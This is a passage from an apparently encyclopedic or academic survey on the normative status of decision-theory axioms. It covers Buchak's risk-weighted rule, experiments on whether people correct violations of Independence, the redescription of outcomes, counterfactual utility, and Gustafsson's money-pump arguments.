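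The axioms are weaker than Savage's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one of them is a version of the Sure Thing Principle that applies only when events have the same order from worst to best under every act. Allais's gambles don't meet this condition, because ticket 1 is worse than tickets 35–100 if the person has A, but better if she has D.

The woman easily passes Sugden's test, because a single set of reasons determines both her choices. She wants more money, gives extra weight to how badly things might go, and applies the same weighting rule every time. Paul Samuelson and John Broome have worried that people who violate Independence evaluate outcomes inconsistently, and she does lose 28.8 on ticket 1 in one choice and 23.1 in the other. But $2,400 has the same utility for her in both choices. Only its weight changes, because the weight depends on what the other tickets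 pay. Calling this inconsistent assumes that a prize's weight may depend only on its own probability, which is the point in dispute.

In *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory* (2015), Richard Pettigrew offers an argument that does not simply assume this. He holds that the value a person gives an option should be her best estimate of its utility, and he uses a result of Bruno de Finetti's to argue that good estimates must be expected values. For example, with r(p) = p^1.2 and money as utility, the woman values a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads at about 0.435, and a bet that pays $1 on tails at the same amount. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so the squares of her two errors add up to about 0.508 however the coin lands. If she had valued each bet at 0.5, the total would have been 0.5. Her figures are therefore certain to be less accurate than others she could have chosen.

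This is a good argument against using 0.435 as an estimate, but the woman need not use it as one. She can estimate that the bet will pay 50 cents on average and still be willing to swap it for a certain 44 cents. Pettigrew's premise that the value of an option is an estimate of its utility does not allow her estimate to differ from the value she places on the bet. The premise may be correct, but it is a substantive claim about how to evaluate risky options, so anyone who relies on it is no longer appealing only to consistency. Pettigrew also thinks expected utility theory can accommodate cautious preferences if we describe the outcomes in more detail.

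R. A. Briggs raises two objections in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015). The first is that a series of choices can lead people who violate the principle to a plan that is worse than another available plan whatever happens. This objection belongs with the money-pump arguments. The second is that they lose a useful way to simplify decisions. Savage could ignore 89 of his 100 tickets, whereas a follower of Buchak's rule always has to consider what the other tickets pay. This is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to use the axioms as Savage did, but having to do more work to apply a rule doesn't make a person inconsistent.

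Buchak answered both Pettigrew and Briggs in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015). She maintains that people who follow her rule are rational and that expected utility theory does not capture their preferences, but she grants that Pettigrew and Briggs reveal some drawbacks of her theory.

Another disadvantage is that cautious people will sometimes refuse free information. Suppose the woman has to choose between A and B, and someone offers to tell her first whether the winning ticket is among the first 34. If it is, she will choose between $2,400 and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Her rule values that chance at about 2,412, so she would gamble. But planning to gamble in that event is the same as choosing A, which she now values at 2,398, less than B. Unless she can commit to B in advance, she would rather not be told.

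It is strange for someone who wants money to avoid learning which tickets might win, but her preferences at any one time do not conflict. Before she hears the news, the safe option gives her a guarantee across all 100 tickets, and afterwards only 34 tickets are left. Her critics need to explain why her later preferences should agree with her earlier ones.

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a different objection in *Risk Writ Large* (2017). Buchak's rule is supposed to cover everything that matters to a person, but the usual examples treat a gamble as if nothing else in her life were uncertain. Suppose the woman also owns shares that will be worth somewhere between $0 and $100,000, with every value equally likely whichever ticket wins. If we apply her rule to her total wealth, A is better than B by about $9, almost exactly the difference between their average payments. She still prefers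 C to D, so the Allais pattern disappears. With so much else uncertain, B no longer guarantees her anything worth protecting, and ticket 1 just makes her somewhat poorer than she would have been.

The effect is smaller when the prizes are large compared with a person's other risks, as they were in Allais's version. Even so, Thoma and Weisberg find that on one natural way of including those risks, a person who follows the model in Buchak's book is risk-seeking in Allais's choices. This weakens the case for the theory, because Allais's problem was one of the main reasons to want it. If most people's futures are very uncertain, the rule may not recommend the choices it was supposed to defend. But the objection does not show that the rule is inconsistent. A person who follows it has coherent preferences about her whole fortune, though they may not be the ones Allais described.

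### Do people think they have made a mistake?

Savage took his own change of mind as a sign that the principle was right. Several experimenters have tested whether other people also change their minds when they learn they have broken an axiom.

In an experiment published in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people choices that were likely to make them violate the axioms, then discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, count his results as early evidence that people want to correct violations of Transitivity. But they also point out that the experiments of that period had small samples and little or no payment, and that the experimenter often guided the conversations, so participants may have changed their answers to please him.

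In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices like Allais's. Those who had broken the Sure Thing Principle then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When they chose again, few changed their minds, and breaking the principle was still the most common response.

A later experiment repeated the test with 147 volunteers and real payments. At first, 60 of them broke the principle, about half following Allais's pattern and half the opposite one. After reading the arguments, 61 broke it, 50 following Allais's pattern and 11 the opposite one. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it to obey the principle, and Allais's argument persuaded 31 of the 87 who read it to adopt his pattern. The arguments had an effect, since most people abandoned the opposite pattern, which nobody had defended,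 but they did not make the principle more popular overall.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They first showed 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, a set of rules that included six axioms. Coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries with prizes from $0 to $30. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, which could affect their pay. The rules also included the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", to test whether people would accept any rule they were shown.

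About 85 per cent accepted each axiom, and about 10 per cent accepted each opposite. For Independence the figures were 83 and 14 per cent. The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, some of which earlier studies had found likely to produce violations. Of those who had accepted Independence, 75 per cent broke it at least once. The experimenters showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and let them drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do nothing. They also ran a shorter version online with 500 people, which concentrated on Independence:

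| Rule accepted and then broken | Violations | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite of Independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of Independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

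(In the remaining cases, people made some other change, such as choosing differently but still breaking the rule.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the axioms are mistakes by people's own standards. This is fair for the six axioms together, because participants changed their choices to fit an axiom far more often than they dropped it. The evidence about Independence is much weaker. Online participants were exactly as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite of Independence as to fit Independence itself, which suggests that some of them would have deferred to any rule they had previously accepted. People who did well on a test of careful thinking dropped Independence about as often as they changed their choices to fit it (30 and 27 per cent of the time). Those who did badly changed their choices more often than they dropped the axiom (36 and 17 per cent).

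Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2026, counting each participant's answers together instead of treating every violation as independent evidence. People still accepted all six axioms more often than their opposites. But only two axioms had a reliable difference in how willing people were to correct their choices to fit the axiom rather than its opposite. These were transitivity and the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires someone who picks an option from three to pick it again when one of the others is removed. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, although the effect was smaller. On average, participants corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the axiom, compared with 7 per cent for its opposite.

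The laboratory experiment also included *branch independence*, an axiom that Allais's choices directly violate. It requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when a part they share is replaced. Participants changed their choices to fit this axiom in 55 per cent of 22 violations and never simply dropped it, which seems to support Savage. But all 22 violations came from a single question, and the difference from the opposite rule is statistically significant under the original method of analysis but not under the one Bayle and colleagues prefer.

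Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tested branch independence and three other axioms with a different design. They left out the opposite rules, which might have made the axioms look good by comparison, and displayed each pair of lotteries so that participants could see what they would have won by choosing differently. Participants could revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. The experimenters counted a violation as intentional if the participant kept it and ended up rejecting the axiom, and as a mistake if the participant changed their choices to fit the axiom and ended up accepting it. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could classify about half of the participants. Of these, 52 per cent broke at least one axiom intentionally, 24 per cent made only mistakes and 24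 per cent broke none.

People can also notice conflicts among their choices without being shown an axiom. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students hypothetical questions about investing for retirement, then showed them any inconsistencies in their answers and let them reconsider. The students' revised choices were, on average, more consistent with almost all the axioms tested.

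The experiments suggest that whether people accept an axiom depends partly on how they learn about it. Many people accept independence when it is presented as an abstract rule about coloured circles and nobody has mentioned a reason to break it. It appeals less when it is presented alongside a concrete choice and an argument like Allais's. Transitivity does better in most of these tests, but Herweg and colleagues found more intentional violations of it than mistakes when the display made regret easy to anticipate.

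### What second thoughts can show

The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 calling a person's behaviour irrational if she would want to change it once someone had explained what was wrong with it. This standard can identify a conflict in someone who accepts Independence as a rule for all her choices but also prefers B and C. She can remove the conflict by giving up either the rule or one of the preferences.

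However, the conflict exists only because she accepts the rule. The people who accepted the *opposite* of Independence and then broke it were also in conflict with themselves, but nobody would infer that rationality requires the opposite of Independence. So these experiments can show that a person has broken a rule she accepts, but not that her preferences were inconsistent before she accepted it.

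It is also hard to tell why people refuse to change their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 49 per cent of their violations of *stochastic dominance* as they were. This axiom requires a person to choose a lottery if it gives her at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. It was the most popular of the six axioms, so most of those people probably had not thought it over and rejected it. Some were probably tired, since the study found signs that people revised less as the session went on, and others may not have understood the explanation. Bayle and colleagues suggest that axioms about mixtures of lotteries may be too complicated for people to recognize their own violations. So the persistence of Allais's pattern is better evidence when people have read and understood the arguments on both sides.

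Even a considered endorsement of an axiom would not settle whether it has normative force. A gentleman might reflect for years on the duelling code, approve of every article and still have no reason to fight. His approval is evidence of a reason only if he is good at recognizing reasons of that kind. Mongin finds a response to this in Allais's phrase "the experimental definition of rationality". He recommends that experimenters record people's reasons as well as their choices, use both to identify the rational people, and give special weight to the rules those people endorse. But it is difficult to identify them fairly. If experimenters count following Independence as a sign of rationality, the endorsements will automatically support Independence. If they use some other sign, such as skill with probability or the ability to explain one's choices, they need a reason to think that people who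 show it are also good judges of risk.

Such an experiment could do more to support Allais's position than Savage's. Savage claims that *every* rational person must obey the Sure Thing Principle, so a few clear-headed people who understand it, can state their reasons and still prefer B and C would be evidence against his claim. Even if everyone in the experiment obeyed the principle, Buchak could still be right that maximizing expected utility is one of several rational ways to treat risk.

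## Can any set of choices be made consistent by redescribing the options?

A person breaks Transitivity or Independence only if she treats the same option or outcome differently in different comparisons, so her critics need to know when two outcomes are the same. Cathy's defenders could deny that her £20 prizes are the same outcome. Allais's defenders could say that winning nothing after giving up a guaranteed prize is a different outcome from winning nothing otherwise. If a theorist may always describe outcomes more finely, it isn't obvious that anybody ever breaks an axiom.

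### The guest who never takes the largest piece

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. One of his examples is a guest who likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest piece. If the plate holds a small piece and a medium piece, she takes the small one. If it also holds a large piece, she takes the medium one.

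She picks y when x and z are also available, but picks only x when z is removed. This breaks both the condition on which Samuelson rebuilt consumer theory and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, yet she follows one simple rule throughout. Sen's *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012) also lists two axioms for gambles, Independence and the Sure Thing Principle, among the conditions that he thinks nobody can defend on purely internal grounds.

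A defender of these conditions can reply that the labels "x" and "y" leave out something the guest cares about. Taking y from the first plate means taking the largest piece, but taking it from the second does not. If these are different options, she never reversed a choice.

However, this reply can defend any choices at all, because the axioms rule out nothing if options can be redescribed without limit. If we describe each option together with the menu it comes from, "y from {x, y}" and "y from {x, y, z}" are different options, and no option appears on more than one menu. We can then assign a utility of 1 to every option a person takes and 0 to every option she leaves. This puts all the options in a complete and transitive order, and she maximizes utility whatever she takes. The same is true of a guest who chooses by rolling dice. If she chose differently from the same menu on Monday and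 Tuesday, we could add the day to the description.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, describe a way to limit redescription. Taking y from one menu is the same option as taking y from another if the two match in every feature that the person's criteria refer to. For the guest, the features could be the size of the piece and whether it is the largest on the plate. Her choices can then be inconsistent again. Suppose she takes the medium piece from a plate of small, medium and large, but the small piece from a plate of small, medium and huge. Neither piece is the largest on either plate, so both keep the same description, and she has ranked them in opposite ways.

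Choosing these features involves a judgment about values, even if the description includes only plain facts, such as which piece is largest, and leaves out the verdict that taking it is rude. There are countless facts about a plate of cake, including its colour and who baked it, and we put "largest" into the description because we know the guest's rule. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore grant that their method removes the violations without answering Sen's main point.

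Sen argues that every consistency condition has reasonable exceptions. The guest's case does not establish this, because she satisfies the conditions once we describe her options properly. Sen also argues that we can't apply the conditions until we know what a person is trying to do. The guest's case strongly supports this claim, because we can identify the proper description only from her aims.

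Another repair keeps the original descriptions of the options and adds norms. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) represent a norm as a list of options that a person may not take from particular menus. A choice is then rational if the option is at least as good as every other *permitted* option on the menu. The guest's norm forbids y on the first plate and z on the second, so she can prefer more cake to less and take the largest piece she is allowed. This is closer to how she would explain her choices. But Bossert and Suzumura allow almost any list that leaves something permitted on each menu, including one that forbids everything the person didn't choose. With that list, any choice counts as rational. To exclude such lists, we need to know which norms the person accepts.

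Some apparent reversals need no special treatment. In an example from the 1950s by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer orders fish when the menu offers steak or fish, but switches to steak when the waiter adds that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. He thinks that only good restaurants serve these and that a bad one would ruin a steak, so he infers from the longer menu that the steak will be good. He prefers good steak to fish and fish to bad steak, and these preferences can be stated without mentioning menus. The guest's rule is harder to accommodate because "the largest piece" has no meaning apart from a particular plate.

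### Maurice stays at home

John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) uses the same difficulty against a view inspired by Hume. An *extreme* Humean thinks no preferences are irrational. A *moderate* Humean thinks no single preference is irrational, but some sets of preferences are, such as those that violate Transitivity. The consistency reading seems to need only moderate Humeanism, since it requires people's preferences to be consistent with each other but doesn't restrict what they want.

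Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. This looks like a cycle. Maurice can answer that staying at home is two different outcomes. Write H(Rome) for staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and H(mountains) for staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. His preferences are then

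H(Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H(mountains),

and there is no cycle.

The trouble is that anyone can give this answer. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If buying Fiat is two outcomes, Herb has no cycle either:

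Fiat(Renault) ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat(Volkswagen).

Broome limits redescription by appealing to reasons. He counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The same limit can be expressed as *rational requirements of indifference*, which let a theorist distinguish outcomes as finely as she likes but require a rational person to be indifferent between any two that do not differ in a way that justifies a preference. If Herb has no reason to value Fiat shares differently depending on which alternative he turned down, he must be indifferent between Fiat(Renault) and Fiat(Volkswagen). But his other preferences put one at the top of his ranking and the other at the bottom, so he violates Transitivity after all. Maurice does not violate it, as long as cowardice really does make staying at home worse.

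A requirement of indifference gives the sensible verdict in both cases, but it is a judgment about two particular outcomes rather than about structure. It rules out a preference between them on the grounds that there is no good reason for it. This judgment is fairly modest, since it doesn't decide whether Maurice should care more about comfort or courage, but it does imply that something Herb cares about doesn't matter. Broome concludes that the moderate position is unstable. A Humean who accepts requirements of indifference admits that some single preferences are irrational, and one who rejects them has to allow any pattern of preferences among the options people actually choose between.

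Filipović objects that it is often unclear what justifies a preference. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly watching it after refusing to climb one. Broome ties justification to whether a difference makes the outcome better or worse. Filipović argues that we can't know whether feeling silly makes the evening worse in the relevant way unless we already know whether Maurice may reasonably mind it. And if we count this feeling, he sees no principled reason to exclude Herb's hatred of Fiat. Broome's test is therefore hard to apply, though anyone who judges reasons faces hard cases. The problem is more serious for a defender of the consistency reading, who hoped to avoid such judgments.

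### Can the person's own concerns fix the descriptions?

A moderate Humean may answer that the chooser decides what matters. In *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018), Mamou argues that standard decision theory assumes a description includes everything relevant to the chooser. Once her concerns have fixed the description, she can't escape a cycle in her preferences by inventing a new description. Mamou leaves the question of which descriptions are legitimate to a separate theory.

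Herb is a good test of this reply. If he cares only about returns, and believes that Fiat's return doesn't depend on which other shares he could have bought, then buying Fiat counts as the same outcome by his own standards, whatever the alternative. His preferences are then cyclic, and we can say so without telling him what is worth wanting. But if he also cares about which shares are offered together, as his feelings suggest, the description has to include that, and the cycle disappears. Filipović therefore thinks that limits based on the person's own interests permit too much. Anyone whose preferences appear cyclic ranks some option differently in different comparisons, and usually has a reason that can be added to the description.

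This objection is decisive if we learn what a person cares about only from her preferences. Herb's preferences distinguish the two Fiat outcomes, so the difference would automatically be relevant to him. To show that anyone's preferences are cyclic, we need evidence of her concerns that is independent of the preferences we are testing. That is awkward for a constructivist, who wants to define utilities by preferences alone. Realists can use such evidence, but they then treat the axioms as requiring preferences to match concerns the person already has.

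James Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, tries to find the evidence in a wider set of preferences. Maurice can never choose between H(Rome) and mountaineering, because if mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning it down. But he can still consider which he would like better if he could stay at home without being a coward. Dreier calls this a *non-practical preference*. Maurice prefers H(Rome) to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to H(mountains), so Transitivity requires him to prefer H(Rome) to both mountaineering and H(mountains). If he finds on reflection that turning down mountaineering makes no difference to how he values an evening at home, he does not prefer H(Rome) to H(mountains), and his preferences really were cyclic.

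So Transitivity does rule something out, and Dreier doesn't need to decide whether cowardice matters. But it rules out no pattern of *practical* preferences, meaning preferences between options a person could actually choose between. Herb may sincerely prefer Fiat(Renault) to both Volkswagen and Fiat(Volkswagen), and his preferences then satisfy Transitivity. Filipović objects that adding these imaginary comparisons doesn't make Herb's real preferences any less circular, or explain why they should count as rational.

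A defender of the consistency reading should probably accept that Herb is consistent, since his preferences fit his odd concern, and say that he is irrational in another way. We already have to say this about Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. This answer preserves the difference between structural and substantive rationality, but it also means that an observer who sees only what people choose can never show that they are inconsistent. She also has to know how they understand their options, and in practice she will often judge this by what it would be reasonable for them to care about.

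Filipović prefers to stop redescribing outcomes and accept that requirements such as Transitivity hold only in some areas of life. On this view, Herb's cycle could be irrational because he is investing, while Maurice's is acceptable because he is choosing a holiday. This keeps the axiom strict where it applies, but it makes Transitivity unlike logical consistency, since a contradiction is an error on any subject. We would also need judgments about reasons to decide where the axiom applies.

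### Outcomes that can't happen

Describing outcomes more finely also causes a technical problem in Savage's theory. Savage assumes that any outcome can be paired with any state, which Broome calls the *Rectangular Field Assumption*. This already allowed impossible combinations, such as drinking lemonade in hot weather on a cold day, and redescription adds stranger ones.

Suppose the traveller values a trip to Bangkok more when it is guaranteed. To explain her preferences, we could list "a guaranteed trip to Bangkok" as a separate outcome. Savage's theory must then include an act that yields a guaranteed trip to Bangkok if it rains and a trip to Amsterdam if it stays dry. No such act is possible, because a trip that depends on the rain isn't guaranteed. Yet the theorem assumes that she ranks this act against all the others.

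The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension within the theory. The Sure Thing Principle is plausible only if the description of an outcome includes every way in which its value depends on what would have happened in other states. If descriptions leave this information out, the principle has clear exceptions. But the more of it they include, the more impossible acts there are, and the theorem depends on preferences about those acts too.

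Dreier thinks the impossible acts are not a serious problem. His defence of non-practical preferences helps with cases like Maurice's. An evening at home after turning down Rome is possible, and so is a day in the mountains, even though nobody could be offered a choice between the two. The defence helps much less with a guarantee that depends on the weather, because the traveller has no coherent situation to imagine.

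Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem, since it ranks only propositions that the person thinks could be true. It also makes Dreier's comparisons look ordinary. If a preference is about which news one would rather receive, Maurice can compare the news that he stayed at home after turning down Rome with the news that he went mountaineering, without having to imagine choosing between them. But a theorist who switches from Savage to Jeffrey to describe outcomes freely usually gives up unique probabilities.

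### What would have happened otherwise

A recent dispute in statistics concerns the same question. When a doctor chooses between a standard drug and a new one, each patient has two *potential outcomes*, one for each drug, though only one will happen. A standard utility function depends on what the doctor does and what actually happens. A *counterfactual utility* function also depends on what would have happened with the other drug. For example, a doctor who takes "do no harm" seriously may think it worse to kill a patient who would have survived on the standard drug than to fail to save one whom only the new drug could have saved.

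Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil argued in 2025 that such utilities break von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Their example is Russian roulette with a choice of two guns, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose a player assigns 1 unit of utility to surviving with the first gun when the second would have killed her, but only half a unit to the reverse, and nothing to any other result. If the two guns' results are independent, the expected utilities are

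5/6 × 1/7 × 1 = 5/42 for the first gun,

1/6 × 6/7 × 1/2 = 3/42 for the second.

She should therefore choose the gun that is more likely to kill her, which is absurd.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can be reasonable in another setting. A judge can release a defendant or impose cash bail, which may lead to detention. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would commit no new crime if released, and 6/7 would commit none under bail. If the outcomes under release and bail are again independent, bail prevents a new crime in 6 of 42 cases and causes one in 5 of 42. A judge who thinks it twice as bad for the state to cause a new crime as to fail to prevent one would choose release.

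They also show how such preferences can form a cycle. Three treatments lead to these health scores, each with probability 1/3:

| Treatment | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 |

A doctor might want the treatment that is more likely to turn out better than the one she rejects. If the scores of treatments A, B and C are independent, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so her preferences among probability distributions over *actual* scores are cyclic.

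If the descriptions also include what would have happened otherwise, the cycle disappears. "A instead of B", "B instead of C" and "C instead of A" tie for first, with an expected utility of 5/9 each, and the three reverse choices tie for last, with 4/9 each. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences over these richer prospects obey all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms if and only if some counterfactual utility function represents them. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's own theorem applied to a larger set of outcomes, so it doesn't need a new proof.

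The doctor's ranking has the same structure as the one that made every guest consistent, with everything she chooses tied at the top and everything she rejects tied at the bottom. But here we began with her aim, which was to do better than the rejected treatment. Preferring B to A would be a mistake given that aim, though without it we could have found some counterfactual utilities to fit that preference too. The theorem also requires many comparisons that she will never face, such as ranking "A instead of B" against "B instead of C". She even has to consider policies that she could follow only if she knew in advance how each patient would respond to every treatment.

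To get back to standard utilities, Koch and colleagues add a fifth axiom, the *irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes*. It requires indifference between two prospects that involve the same decision for the same kind of patient and give the same probabilities of each actual outcome, whatever would have happened otherwise. This has the form of one of Broome's requirements of indifference. Koch and colleagues don't claim that rationality demands it, since they think the right utility function depends on the decision and on who is making it. So a critic who calls the doctor's preferences irrational has to add to the four axioms an argument that what would have happened otherwise gives the doctor no reason to prefer one outcome to another. That is easy to believe about the two guns, where all that matters is staying alive, but much harder about a judge who may cause a crime by locking someone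 up.

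## Do money pumps show that inconsistent preferences defeat themselves?

Critics of cyclic preferences also try to show that a person who has them loses by her own standards. This argument seems to avoid any judgment about her reasons. It uses a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable by her preferences but together leave her worse off by those same preferences.

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955. An academic is negotiating with a dean, who has three contracts on his desk:

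| Contract | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for rank. She holds contract A when the dean hints that she could have C for $20. She pays, because she prefers C. She then pays $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

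The fee does not have to be $20. If she really prefers one contract to another, there should be some amount, however small, that she would pay to switch to the one she prefers.

### Foresight

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) thinks this version proves little, because the academic treats each offer as if it were the last. A person who loses money to someone better informed isn't necessarily irrational, so a convincing pump has to work on someone who knows the whole series of offers in advance.

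Suppose she knows that the dean will make these three offers and will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can then use *backward induction*, which means working out what she would do at the end and reasoning back from there. At the third offer she would have B and would pay for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and $60 less, while refusing it would leave her with C and $20 less. She prefers C, so she would refuse the second offer. Knowing this, she can accept the first, and the pump fails because she pays only $20 and ends up with C, which she prefers to A.

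Gustafsson's redesigned pump, which he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, asks for the money first:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A and hear no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can exchange A for B at no charge.
3. If she refuses again, she can exchange A for C at no charge. If she refuses this too, she keeps A and pays nothing.

At the last offer she would take C. She would therefore accept the second offer, because refusing it would leave her with C and she prefers B. Refusing the first offer would then leave her with B, and she would rather have A and $20 less. So she accepts the first offer and pays $20 for a contract she already held and could have kept by refusing all three offers.

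In some earlier pumps, the dean repeats offers that the academic has turned down. The academic then has to assume that she would still choose rationally after making an irrational choice, and it isn't clear why she should trust herself to do so. The new pump avoids this assumption because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. If it were rational to refuse the first two offers, she could trust herself to choose C at the third. But then refusing the second offer would get her C instead of B, so that refusal would be irrational. The same reasoning then rules out refusing the first offer.

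The argument still needs premises about rationality, mainly that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. Another is *separability*, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen. Gustafsson also assumes that rationality isn't a matter of luck, so preferences that would force a person into an irrational choice in some possible situation are irrational even if she never meets a dean like this one.

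She could try to escape the money pump by redescribing the outcomes, since "A for $20 when I could have had it for nothing" might seem worse to her than B. To block this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. Like Broome, he therefore needs judgments about what a person may rationally care about.

### A pump for people with gaps in their preferences

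Suppose a woman with a post in the army can't say how it compares with one in the church, even if either salary were a dollar or two lower. An exploiter could offer to exchange the army post for the church post, and then the church post for the army post at a salary $1 lower. Neither trade goes against her preferences, and together they cost her $1. But she doesn't have to accept the second trade, and if she keeps the church post, the exploiter gains nothing.

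A careful person would refuse the first exchange. It might leave her with a worse version of what she already has, and it can't lead to anything she prefers. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this caution, and then designs a series of offers that takes advantage of it:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Army post, $1 less | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Army post, $2 less | She gets offer 3 |
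| 3 | Church post | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Church post, $1 less | Army post |

At offer 4 she prefers neither result, so she might choose either. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks leaving her with the church post and $1 less, and can't get her anything she prefers to the church post. If she is cautious, she accepts offer 3. At offer 2 she is therefore choosing between the army post with $2 less and the church post, and she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks leaving her with the army post and $2 less, and can't get her anything she prefers to the army post with $1 less. So she pays $1 at the start, although she could have kept the army post for free by refusing all four offers.

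This argument also assumes that if a small loss on one side leaves the gap open, some small loss on the other side does too. To derive the rule of caution, Gustafsson further assumes that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person will in fact do later, and that if a series of choices is irrational although her preferences and beliefs are not, at least one choice in the series must be irrational.

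He also answers Wedgwood's doubt that anyone could have as many preferences as the axioms require. On his view, a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one compared them. A person needs only a method for reaching a ranking, much as a calculator works without storing the answer to every sum.

The arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity build on this one. The dean's pump works against a cycle of strict preferences whether or not Completeness holds. But Transitivity also rules out other patterns, such as preferring A to B and B to C while having no view about how A compares with C. Gustafsson relies on Completeness to show that these patterns are irrational.

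### Independence and Continuity

The woman who followed Buchak's rule preferred a guaranteed $2,400 to a gamble on 100 tickets, but she would have taken the gamble once she knew that the winning ticket was among the first 34. Both options pay $2,400 on the other 66 tickets. Her preference reverses because of this shared chance, which violates Independence.

Gustafsson's pump for Independence has one draw between two choices. In her case it begins when she holds the guaranteed $2,400:

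- *She pays $1 now.* She gets $2,399 whichever ticket wins.
- *She refuses.* Someone checks the winning ticket.
  - If it is one of tickets 35–100, she gets $2,400.
  - If it is one of tickets 1–34, she can choose again.
    - *She keeps what she has.* She gets $2,400.
    - *She exchanges it for the gamble.* She gets $2,500 on tickets 2–34 and nothing on ticket 1.

She knows that if she refused to pay, she would make the exchange and end up with the original gamble, which she values at just under $2,398. So she pays the dollar and gets $2,399. Yet if she had refused and then kept what she had, she would have received $2,400 whichever ticket won. Briggs's first objection to Buchak's theory is based on this kind of loss.

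The argument doesn't need Completeness against people who reverse a preference. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom also forbids preferring L to M while being indifferent between their mixtures with N. Gustafsson handles this case by making L slightly worse, so that the person still prefers it to M but now prefers the mixture containing M to the one containing L. This step requires Transitivity and the principle that making one prize worse makes the whole lottery worse. He says that Buchak accepts an even stronger principle, so it doesn't beg the question against her. He needs Completeness as a separate premise only against someone who prefers L to M but has no view about how the mixtures compare.

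Gustafsson concedes that he has only "almost" a money-pump argument for Continuity. The believer who puts eternal life above any amount of wealth would pay $1,000 for the slightest increase in her chance of it. A seller can collect the money while running only a minute risk of having to provide anything. But she gets something in return, so she isn't paying for what she could have had for free. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle, that it is irrational to pay a fixed sum for a change that is almost certain to make no difference. He finds this principle compelling, though perhaps less so than the one behind the other pumps, and he grants that an infinite difference in value might justify such a payment.

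He also describes a way of ranking lotteries that violates Continuity but satisfies the other three axioms and can't lead to a sure loss. A person who ranks this way compares two lotteries by their chances of the worst outcome, and considers the chances of better outcomes only to break ties. So even if all the other pumps work, a person can avoid sure losses without maximizing expected utility.

### Is the loss the fault or only a sign of it?

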